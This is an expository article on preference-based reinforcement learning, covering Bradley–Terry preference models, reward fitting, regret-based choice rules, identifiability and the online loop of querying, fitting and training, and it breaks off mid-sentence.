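# Learning a parametric model of human preferences together with reward and policy

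## What is being learned, and why learn it all at once?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act when nobody can write down exactly what it should aim for. A person, the decision maker, looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate what the person cares about, trains the machine accordingly, and then shows the person the new behaviour to compare. Researchers have applied the approach to simulated robots, computer games and language models. Since about 2021 it has often been called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider term because it also covers ratings, corrections and written comments.

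The system starts without a model of the person's preferences, a reward function derived from that model, or a policy for acting. It could learn these one at a time, in that order. Many systems instead revise all three together, although this has drawbacks.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step it observes a *state*, a description of the current situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores a single action $a$ taken in state $s$.

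A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the record of successive states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H$, and a short piece of one is a *segment*. The *return* adds up the rewards along the way:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\, r(s_h,a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

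Normally a designer writes the reward function and the agent observes its values. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) calls this observability of reward "a convenient fiction". A robot's wheels respond to its motors in much the same way for every owner, but owners differ in what they count as a good delivery. People also find it very hard to put exact numbers on how much they like something, and they tend to confuse immediate reward with long-term value, calling a state good because it leads to other good ones.

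Reward functions are hard to design, even for experts. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. In a simulated cancer treatment, the patient's death should carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms cannot handle infinite rewards, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. A designer with several sensible scores may also not know how to weigh them against one another.

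### Three unknowns that depend on each other

For example, a delivery robot might have three routes to a customer's door. The designers have scored each route on speed and smoothness, giving A (1.0, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.7) and C (0.2, 1.0). The customer cares about both qualities, in proportions the designers do not know. If the weight on speed is $w$ and the weight on smoothness is $1-w$, route A is worth $0.2+0.8w$, route B $0.7-0.1w$ and route C $1-0.8w$.

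| Weight on speed | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.44 | A |

The preference parameter is the weight $w$. The reward function uses $w$ to combine a route's two scores into one number. The policy is the robot's choice of route, though on a real robot it would be a controller with thousands of adjustable numbers. The weight determines the reward function, which in turn determines which policy is best.

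The policy also affects what the designers can learn about $w$, because the customer can only compare routes that the robot has driven. Those routes determine which questions the designers can ask, the answers determine which values of $w$ remain possible, and those values determine the next policy.

The forward link loses information, which helps because the robot only needs to know which range $w$ falls in, not its exact value. Route A is best for every $w$ above 5/9 (about 0.56), route C for every $w$ below 3/7 (about 0.43), and route B for values in between. Regan and Boutilier built their method on the same observation about much larger problems. They found good policies with a very imprecise reward function, as long as the questions concentrated on the parts that affected the decision.

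A weight or a reward function alone does not account for the customer's answers, because people are inconsistent. A *preference model* adds a rule that turns scores into choice probabilities. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

### Two places to put the unknown numbers

In one arrangement, the preference parameters are the weights of the reward model. A neural network maps a state and an action to a number, and the program adjusts the weights until the sums of these numbers agree with the person's comparisons. Nobody has to list features such as speed or smoothness in advance. Because the weights determine the reward function, learning the preference parameters amounts to learning the reward.

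The delivery robot is an example of the other arrangement, in which the designers know the objectives but not their relative weights. Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is easy to name what a driver cares about but hard to specify exactly how a driver trades those things off, so they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

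With two objectives, there is only one weight to learn, and a few answers can be enough to determine it. This depends on the two objectives covering everything that matters to the customer. If the customer mostly minds noise under the bedroom window, no value of $w$ can express that, and the fitted weight will be misleading because it was adjusted to fit answers about noise. A neural reward model could in principle learn this preference if its inputs reflected noise, but it has far more parameters to fit and is much less constrained where it has no data.

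### From utility interviews to preference loops

Decision theorists measured preferences long before anyone used them to train robots. Their classic method is the standard gamble of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes its medical form. A patient imagines having a chronic condition, and an interviewer asks whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the patient's answer changes, and that value of $p$ becomes the utility of living with the condition, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best).

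The procedure is gruelling. Patients need training, many still contradict themselves, and the result depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. The prenatal-testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied had more than 70 possible outcomes to value, and they gave up on exact utilities. Their program started with a probability distribution over utility functions, which can be estimated from earlier patients. It asked whichever question was expected to improve the decision most, and stopped once the expected loss from deciding without further answers was small enough. They argued that decision analysis and elicitation are "two parts of one process". Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, went further and treated the choice of questions as a sequential decision problem, with a penalty for taking up the user's time.

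Regan and Boutilier extended this to reinforcement learning. Their program keeps the set of all reward functions consistent with the answers so far and picks the policy with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most a policy could fall short of the best policy for the true reward. If $w$ were completely unknown and the delivery robot could choose only among the three routes, it would take B. That route can fall short by at most 0.4, while A and C can each fall short by 0.8.

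Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, developed separately from preference elicitation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A constant reward, for example, explains any behaviour. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) joined the two fields by treating the demonstrator as a decision maker with hidden preferences. Its method computes a joint posterior, the probability distribution after seeing the data, over the demonstrator's reward function and policy. The policies derived from this posterior served the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour had. The method still requires someone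 to perform the task, and it doesn't ask anyone about their preferences.

Two groups dropped that last requirement in 2011. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, ranked the actions available in a state by running the current policy onward from each one, but their rankings still came from a known reward function. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, got their rankings from an expert. They had swarm robots in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor show it what to do, but can recognise when the behaviour improves. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program fits a score to the rankings, and the robot searches for a policy with a high score to demonstrate next.

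The score is a small case of a reward model with its own unknown weights. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters as it encounters them, and describes each demonstration by a vector $\mu$, the fraction of time spent in each cluster. The score is $\langle w,\mu\rangle$, a weighted sum of those fractions. To find $w$ the program solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle-\langle w,\mu_j\rangle\ \ge\ 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

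for every pair in which the expert preferred $i$ to $j$. In words, it looks for the smallest weights that put each preferred demonstration at least one point ahead, and the terms $\xi_{ij}$ allow violations at a price $C$.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that searched without a learned score and relied on the expert's ranking every time needed 140. The expert was a program that ranked trajectories by how close they came to the goal and how soon.

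In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected that such demonstrations have to be long and that ranking them asks a lot of the expert. They instead showed the expert pairs of short segments from the same starting state, ten steps long in some tasks. They also left out the reward function and inferred a posterior over the parameters of a target policy, assuming that the expert tends to prefer the segment closer to what that policy would have done. This is simpler, but a policy is harder to reuse in new conditions than a reward function, which Wirth and colleagues describe as a compact and transferable definition of a task. For example, a delivery company that knows a customer's weights can plan a new route when a street closes, but a copy of the customer's ideal driver on the old streets would be less useful.

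### Why fitting the reward once is not enough

The simple approach is *offline* learning, which means collecting all the comparisons, fitting the reward model, and then training the policy. This gives the policy a fixed target, and the decision maker is finished once the comparisons are collected. In *online* learning, the decision maker has to keep answering questions about the policy's behaviour as it changes.

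The problem with learning offline is *distribution shift*. The comparisons come from whatever behaviour was available at the start, which is usually random or clumsy. Training then moves the policy into states that the data hardly cover, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Suppose the delivery robot can at first drive only routes A and B, because its steering is too rough for C. The customer prefers B. Assuming the answer is free of error, $w$ is below 5/9. Customers with $w=0.5$ and $w=0.3$ would both give that answer, but the second would be better off with C. Repeating the question about A and B would not help. One comparison of B with C would show whether C is better for this customer, but the robot has to learn to drive C first.

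The gap is wider with a reward model built from raw experience. Akrour and colleagues analysed a toy problem called RiverSwim, in which an agent starts at the left end of a row of states and should reach the right end. Suppose there are ten states, and the expert has preferred a policy that gets as far as state 5 to one that stops at state 2. The fitted weights are 1/3 on each of states 3, 4 and 5 and zero elsewhere. States 6 to 10 get zero because neither policy visited them, so no constraint involves them, and the fit keeps weights as small as possible. A policy that reaches state 6, or even a perfect one that reaches state 10, therefore scores exactly the same as one that stops at state 5, and further training on this score will not push the agent onward.

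Akrour and colleagues got around this by adding a bonus for behaviour unlike anything already demonstrated. A follow-up paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), replaced the single fitted weight vector with all the vectors consistent with the rankings, some of which do give value to undiscovered states.

None of these early experiments directly compared a loop with a reward model fitted once. The maze baseline had no model at all. The closest comparison is by Wilson and colleagues, who drew some queries from their initial guess about the policy, ignoring earlier answers, and others from policies that the answers so far had made plausible. On mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, it took more than 500 queries of the first kind to match 50 of the second. The uninformed pairs tended to look alike, and later ones repeated earlier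 ones. The 50 were also chosen for how much they would change the posterior, which explains part of the difference. On two other tasks, a swinging robot arm and a bicycle, the gap was slight. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues attributed this partly to good policies not being rare among the ones they drew at random. Asking everything up front seems to require many more queries when early behaviour includes nothing close to what the person wants, and only slightly more otherwise.

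### A target that moves

A drawback of this loop is that the reward model changes while the policy is learning from it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as training in a non-stationary environment. They advise, for example, against letting the learning rate decay to zero, because the policy could then no longer adapt to corrections in the reward model.

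A correction to the weights can be abrupt. In RiverSwim, once the expert has seen and preferred a policy that reaches state 6, the weight on that state jumps from 0 to 1, three times the weight on state 5. Weights can also fall. Akrour and colleagues contrast them with the optimal value function of standard reinforcement learning, whose estimate for a state can only rise as better policies are found. A preference weight measures whether visiting a state distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones *among those seen so far*, so a state that looked highly beneficial early in training, when most policies never reached it, may lose its weight once every policy reaches it and the expert is choosing on other grounds.

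This makes progress hard to measure. If the robot's score drops between rounds, its driving may have got worse, or the new answers may have changed the scale. The two scores come from different reward functions, so nobody can compare them directly. The simulated studies avoided the problem by measuring the final behaviour against the simulated teacher's hidden standard. With a real customer, there is no such standard to check against, and the only option is to ask more questions.

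## How can a person's preferences be written as a model with parameters?

A customer who slightly prefers route A to route B will still sometimes pick B. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by turning the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the items are trajectories or segments, and the score is normally the return.

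### From scores to probabilities

Suppose that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce–Shepard choice rule. If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under a reward model with parameters $\theta$, then

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\theta(\tau_1)-R_\theta(\tau_2))}}=\sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau_1)-R_\theta(\tau_2)\big)$$

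Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}$ gives the second. The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Each one-point increase in the score difference multiplies the odds of preferring the higher-scoring option by $e$, or about 2.7.

When the query shows segments, each segment's score is the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this sum the *partial return* in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They note that nearly all recent work assumes people choose between segments by partial return, and they think this assumption is wrong.

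### Fitting the weights to the answers

Let $\tau_i^+$ be the trajectory that the person chose in comparison $i$, and $\tau_i^-$ the one they rejected. The log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the answers they gave:

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau_i^+)-R_\theta(\tau_i^-)\big)$$

Fitting means finding the $\theta$ that makes $\ell$ as large as possible. Programs usually do this by minimising $-\ell$, the cross-entropy loss. If the person calls two trajectories equal, the program can count that as half an answer for each.

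The derivative of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\big(\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i^+)-\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i^-)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Each answer raises the score of the chosen trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, and a surprising answer moves the weights further than an expected one.

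For the delivery robot, the return is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ holds a route's speed and smoothness scores, and the gradient of the return with respect to $w$ is $\phi$. The weights start at 2 for speed and 1 for smoothness. Route A then has a return of 2.2, B has 1.9 and C has 1.4, so the probability of preferring A to B is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$. The customer picks B. The difference in features between B and A is $(-0.4,\,0.5)$, so one gradient step of size 1 adds $0.574\times(-0.4,\,0.5)$ to the weights and gives $(1.770,\,1.287)$. Route A still has a higher return than B. The table shows what happens as the customer keeps picking B over A.

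| Times the customer has picked B over A | Weights | A | B | C | Probability of A over B | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.000, 1.000) | 2.200 | 1.900 | 1.400 | 0.574 | A |
| 1 | (1.770, 1.287) | 2.028 | 1.963 | 1.641 | 0.516 | A |
| 2 | (1.564, 1.545) | 1.873 | 2.020 | 1.858 | 0.463 | B |
| 3 | (1.378, 1.777) | 1.734 | 2.071 | 2.053 | 0.417 | B |
| 4 | (1.212, 1.985) | 1.609 | 2.117 | 2.228 | 0.376 | C |

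B becomes the best route after the second answer, as the designers would want. But after the fourth answer C ranks first, although the customer has never compared C with anything. This happens because every answer about A and B pushes the weights in the same direction, towards smoothness, and C is the smoothest route. To determine both weights, the program needs feature differences that point in at least two directions, which is another reason to ask about B and C.

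The weights also have no best finite values if the customer always picks B, because the likelihood keeps rising as B's lead grows. Programs deal with this by stopping early or penalising large weights. A less consistent customer, who picks B seven times out of ten, has a finite best-fitting lead of $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

With a linear score, the loss is *convex*, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. A program that keeps moving downhill in suitably small steps therefore cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.

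### How consistent the person is

Some people choose the higher-scoring option almost every time, and others are close to guessing. A *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ allows for this:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(R_\theta(\tau_1)-R_\theta(\tau_2))\big)$$

The *temperature* is $1/\beta$. With the starting weights, A scores 0.3 higher than B, so the probability of preferring A to B is 0.507 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.574 at $\beta=1$ and 0.953 at $\beta=10$.

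The predicted choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, so weights of (2, 1) with $\beta=1$ predict the same choices as weights of (20, 10) with $\beta=0.1$. Most programs therefore set $\beta$ to 1. The ratio of the weights then determines the best route, and their size determines how consistently the customer is expected to choose it. Knox and colleagues point out that a separate temperature is useful when the loss has other terms that depend on the reward, because rescaling the reward would change those terms.

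A person might also answer at random some of the time, however large the difference. Knox and colleagues added a constant chance of a random answer and fitted it to their human data, but the predictions were no better.

### Linear features, neural networks and trees

A linear reward model is easy to fit and interpret, but a neural network doesn't need a list of features. The gradient formula still holds for a network, with $\nabla R_\theta$ computed by backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's derivatives. However, the loss is no longer convex in the network's weights, and a designer can learn very little from reading them.

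*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses a decision tree as the reward model. Each branching point compares one number in the state or action with a threshold, for example to check whether a car is within a certain distance of its goal. The tests lead to a leaf, and each leaf has a single reward. To score a trajectory, the model multiplies the number of time steps spent in each leaf by that leaf's reward and adds up the results. This is still a linear model, except that the program also picks the features.

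They replaced Bradley–Terry with Louis Thurstone's rule of 1927, in which each score varies according to a normal distribution and the person picks whichever is higher at that moment. The two rules often behave alike in practice. The fitting has four steps:

1. Least squares turns all the comparisons into one estimated score per trajectory.
2. The program spreads each trajectory's score evenly over its time steps, and a leaf's reward is the average over the steps that fall in it.
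3. It splits whichever leaf, at whichever threshold, most reduces the squared error, and repeats this up to a maximum size.
4. It prunes the tree back, keeping extra leaves only if they improve the predicted comparisons by more than a fixed penalty per leaf.

Bewley and Lecue used about 600 comparisons per task, which would take a person roughly an hour. In the offline tests, a simulated teacher answered the comparisons. Agents trained on the tree did as well as agents trained on the original hand-written reward at balancing a pendulum and driving a car, and slightly worse in a moon-landing game and a maze. With answers from 62 people, the method still worked for the pendulum and the moon landing, but not for the maze or the car.

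The tree shows what went wrong with the car. One leaf sensibly gives a high reward for being close to the goal, but others penalise leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point and reward facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, and in most of the successful examples it had driven forwards. People preferred those examples because the car reached the goal, but the method credits every time step equally, so some of the credit went to staying in the corridor. In the maze, most of the trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the whole upper third earned a high reward and the agent had no incentive to continue to the food. With a neural reward model, a designer would see the same bad driving but would find the cause much harder to trace.

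### Scores without a fixed set of weights

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole functions, here over all the ways of scoring trajectories. The designer doesn't choose features or a network. Instead they choose a *kernel* $k(\tau,\tau')$, a formula for how similar two trajectories are and so how closely their scores should agree. Before any answers, the scores of any group of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution with the kernel's values as covariances. Comparisons update this distribution through the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, though the program has to approximate the result. The expected score of a new trajectory is then

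$$m(\tau)=\sum_i a_i\,k(\tau,\tau_i)$$

where the sum runs over the trajectories that the person has already compared. The coefficients $a_i$ belong to these trajectories, so their number grows with the data. A linear model always has the same weights, however many answers come in.

A Gaussian process can represent preferences that no linear model can. Suppose the customer prefers a moderate speed to a slow or a fast one, with smoothness held equal. In a linear model, the reward can only rise or fall steadily with speed, but a Gaussian process can put the peak in the middle. It also gives wide error bars for trajectories unlike any that the person has compared, which helps in choosing the next question. However, the computation for standard methods grows with the cube of the number of trajectories, and a poorly chosen kernel gives poor predictions. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues applied the approach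 to reward learning in 2020.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Even with unlimited answers, many different reward functions would fit equally well. Adding 5 points to every route's reward leaves the differences between routes the same, so it doesn't change any probability or decision. The unknown scale is also harmless if the only goal is to find the best route.

Adding a constant to the reward at every time step can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Raise every reward by 2, and it gains 1 point per step instead. The difference in total reward between any two segments of equal length stays the same, so both versions fit the person's answers equally well. But under the new version, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where the partial-return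 model did catastrophically badly without a workaround. The problem disappears if every trajectory has the same length. Comparing segments of different lengths also helps, because the constant no longer cancels.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are indistinguishable for several kinds of data. One family comes from *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to a better state and an equal penalty for moving back:

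$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero once the task is over. For example, the delivery robot could earn a point for every metre it gets closer to the door. With no discounting, the bonuses along any complete route add up to the distance from the depot to the door. Comparing complete routes therefore cannot reveal such a bonus, which also leaves the best route unchanged.

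They also proved that these comparisons do not determine the reward on any transition that the robot cannot reach. This is harmless until the environment changes. The learned reward then transfers only as far as the old conditions covered the new ones. For example, if roadworks open a street that was closed, the old answers do not determine the reward for driving on it.

Inconsistent choices can reveal more about a person's preferences than consistent ones. If a customer always picks route A over route B, we learn only that they prefer A. If they pick A 57% of the time, we can also infer that the gap in value is 0.3, provided that the Bradley–Terry rule and its temperature are correct. The size of a gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The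 gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error will prefer the win to the safe result, and the safe result to the loss, in both cases, so these comparisons can't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

Bradley–Terry noise distinguishes the two cases in principle, but doing so would take more answers than anyone will collect. At a temperature of 1, the person would wrongly pick the safe result over the win about once in 8,100 answers if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. The result of Skalse and colleagues also requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, as they say, and there is little reason to think that human mistakes have that form.

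### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Partial return doesn't account for where a segment starts and ends. For example, suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. A segment in which it takes two steps towards the goal and one in which it takes two steps away both have a partial return of −2. The usual model therefore predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either segment, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

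Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\zeta$ with $n$ steps is

$$\text{regret}(\zeta)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return obtainable from state $s$. Moving towards the goal has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Moving away has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The probability of a choice is again logistic, now in the difference in regret, and it predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time. When luck is involved, the full definition compares each action with the best action *on average*, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision if the ticket wins.

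Regret and partial return are closely related. Without discounting, negative regret is the partial return plus $V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$, which is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives conditions under which the two rules make identical predictions: both segments start in the same state, both run until the task ends, and outcomes are deterministic. The choice between the rules therefore matters mainly for short segments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this issue by comparing whole trajectories, but that makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference.

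Knox and colleagues also proved that regret-based answers always identify the best policies, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The answers rank all segments by regret, so the top-ranked segments contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, so together they give the full set of best policies, with or without noise in the answers. The proof does not recover the reward itself, and it assumes that the person can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it.

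To find out how people choose, researchers recruited 143 people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a little, depending on the road surface. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 comparisons of short segments. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the rule assigned to the person's actual answer.

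| Choice rule | Loss on held-out answers | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with its own fitted weight | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's preferences better than partial return does, but not by much, and neither predicts them well. The most accurate rule gave the end of a segment almost as much weight as the rewards inside it, and the start about half as much. People in this experiment seem to have cared where a segment led and partly overlooked how good its starting position was. They had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the data show how people express a goal they were taught, which may differ from how they express their own tastes.

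The choice of rule affected the policies more when there were fewer answers. With about 180 answers or more, both rules led to near-optimal driving every time, but with roughly 20 to 90, the regret rule did so more often. On the first batch of comparisons alone, the partial-return rule did worse than driving at random. Knox and colleagues therefore added a second batch designed to fix its weaknesses, which improved its results.

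Regret is hard to compute because $V^*$ depends on the reward the program is still learning. In principle, the program must find the best policy again every time it adjusts the weights. Knox and colleagues avoided this in their small game by preparing 70 policies in advance, recording how much of each feature every policy would collect, and approximating $V^*$ by the best of the 70 under the current weights. This approach is much harder to use for a robot with cameras and continuous movements. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between partial return and regret, which accounts for the value of the last state and action but drops some of regret's assumptions.

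### When neither option is better

All of these rules assume that one number sums up each option. A customer choosing between a fast, jerky ride and a slow, smooth one may be unable to say which is better. Programs commonly discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat them as evidence that the person's objectives conflict. They allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They cite psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when allowed to put it off.

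In their framework each trajectory has $d$ scores, one for each objective, and $\delta$ is the list of differences between two trajectories. They require a sensible choice rule to meet these conditions:

- If the first option is far better on every objective, "first" is the most likely answer, and likewise for "second".
- If the options are equal on every objective, "equally good" is the most likely answer.
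- If each option is far better on some objective, "incomparable" is the most likely answer.

They then proved that with two or more objectives, no rule that meets these conditions has a loss that is convex in $\delta$ for all four answers. The proof is by contradiction. Take two objectives and suppose that the first option gains on one exactly what it loses on the other, so $\delta=(x,-x)$. The options are equal at $x=0$ and conflict sharply when $x$ is far from zero in either direction. Once a convex function starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply. So if the loss for some answer levels off at a finite value in both directions, it must be the same for every $x$.

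1. At both ends "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. Its probability is therefore some constant $p$ along the whole line.
2. In the middle "equally good" is the most likely answer, so its probability there is above $p$. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so $p$ is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, its loss could not rise on the way there, so its probability could not drop. It would still be above $p$ at that end, where "incomparable" has to be the most likely answer.
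4. That leaves "first" and "second" to share $1-p$ at each end. Each must stay below $p$, so each is above $1-2p$, which is positive. Their losses are finite at both ends, and their probabilities are constant too.
5. The three constant probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "equally good", even in the middle. This contradicts the second condition.

With one objective there is no line of conflict and the argument doesn't apply, which is why the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can be convex.

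Drago and colleagues' own rule, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. For two objectives the scores are

$$h_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2),\quad h_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2),\quad h_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\quad h_{\text{incomp}}=\gamma_c\,\frac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt2}+\beta_c$$

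Here $\alpha$ and $\beta_c$ are the person's general readiness to answer "equally good" and "incomparable", and $\gamma_c$ is their sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and only the two answers that prefer one option, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. With the original weights of 2 and 1, route A is 1.6 points better than route C on speed and 0.8 worse on smoothness. Ordinary Bradley–Terry gives A a probability of 69%. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta_c=0$ and $\gamma_c=0.5$, the new model gives 24% to A, 11% to C, 27% to "equally good" and 38% to "incomparable".

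The score for "incomparable" measures how unevenly two options differ, which is not quite the same as conflict. The score is also high when one option is much better on one objective and slightly better on the other, although that option is plainly the better choice. A small enough $\gamma_c$ prevents this for two or three objectives, but with four or more, no value of $\gamma_c$ both prevents it and meets the original conditions.

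Because the fitting problem isn't convex, fitting can end in a local minimum that isn't the lowest. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, and part of their bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they avoid getting stuck in a local minimum by splitting the fit into a finite number of convex problems and taking the best result.

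The answers identify the sum of the objectives but only partly identify the separate objectives. With two objectives, they determine each one except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict, since a more sensitive person with milder conflicts would give the same answers. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. Drago and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world. It is not yet known whether people's own "incomparable" answers follow the formula.

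## How does the basic loop of asking, fitting and training work?

Because the policy and the answers affect each other, an online program keeps switching between asking, fitting and training. It maintains a policy $\pi_\phi$, a reward model $\hat r_\theta$, a store $\mathcal B$ of the agent's experience and a list $\mathcal D$ of answered queries. One round goes like this:

1. Run the policy and add the new trajectories to $\mathcal B$.
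2. Cut segments out of the trajectories and choose some pairs.
3. Show each pair to the decision maker and add the answer to $\mathcal D$.
4. Refit $\theta$ to the answers in $\mathcal D$ by lowering the cross-entropy loss.
5. Score the agent's experience with $\hat r_\theta$, and adjust $\phi$ with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the predicted return.
6. Go back to step 1, unless the questions have run out or the person is satisfied.

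A simulated robot can take millions of actions in the time a person needs to give a few hundred answers, so the program usually repeats steps 1 and 5 many times before it returns to step 3. During those repeats, the reward model provides the rewards without new answers from the person.

A designer has to decide how much the policy may change before collecting more human answers. If it hardly changes, the next clips look like the last ones and the answers add little information. A large change may lead the policy to exploit errors in a reward model that was fitted to only a handful of answers.

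### Limiting how far the policy moves

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly limited the size of each policy update. They needed this limit because their reward had hundreds of weights and they asked for only about 15 to 40 comparisons per task on their continuous control problems. The reward of a state is $w\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature in $\phi$ measures how close the state is to one the agent has already visited.

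Many weight vectors agree with so few answers, and the program needs a way to choose among them. Let $\psi(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory, and let $d_k=w\cdot(\psi(\tau_k^+)-\psi(\tau_k^-))$ be the lead that $w$ gives to the preferred trajectory in comparison $k$. The simpler of their two methods solves

$$\max_w\ \sum_k c(d_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w_j|\le 1,\qquad c(x)=\begin{cases}x & x>0\\ 2x & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

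This makes the total lead as large as possible, but a comparison that comes out the wrong way round counts double. The other method is Bayesian. It starts from a normal distribution over $w$ and gives $n$ answers the likelihood

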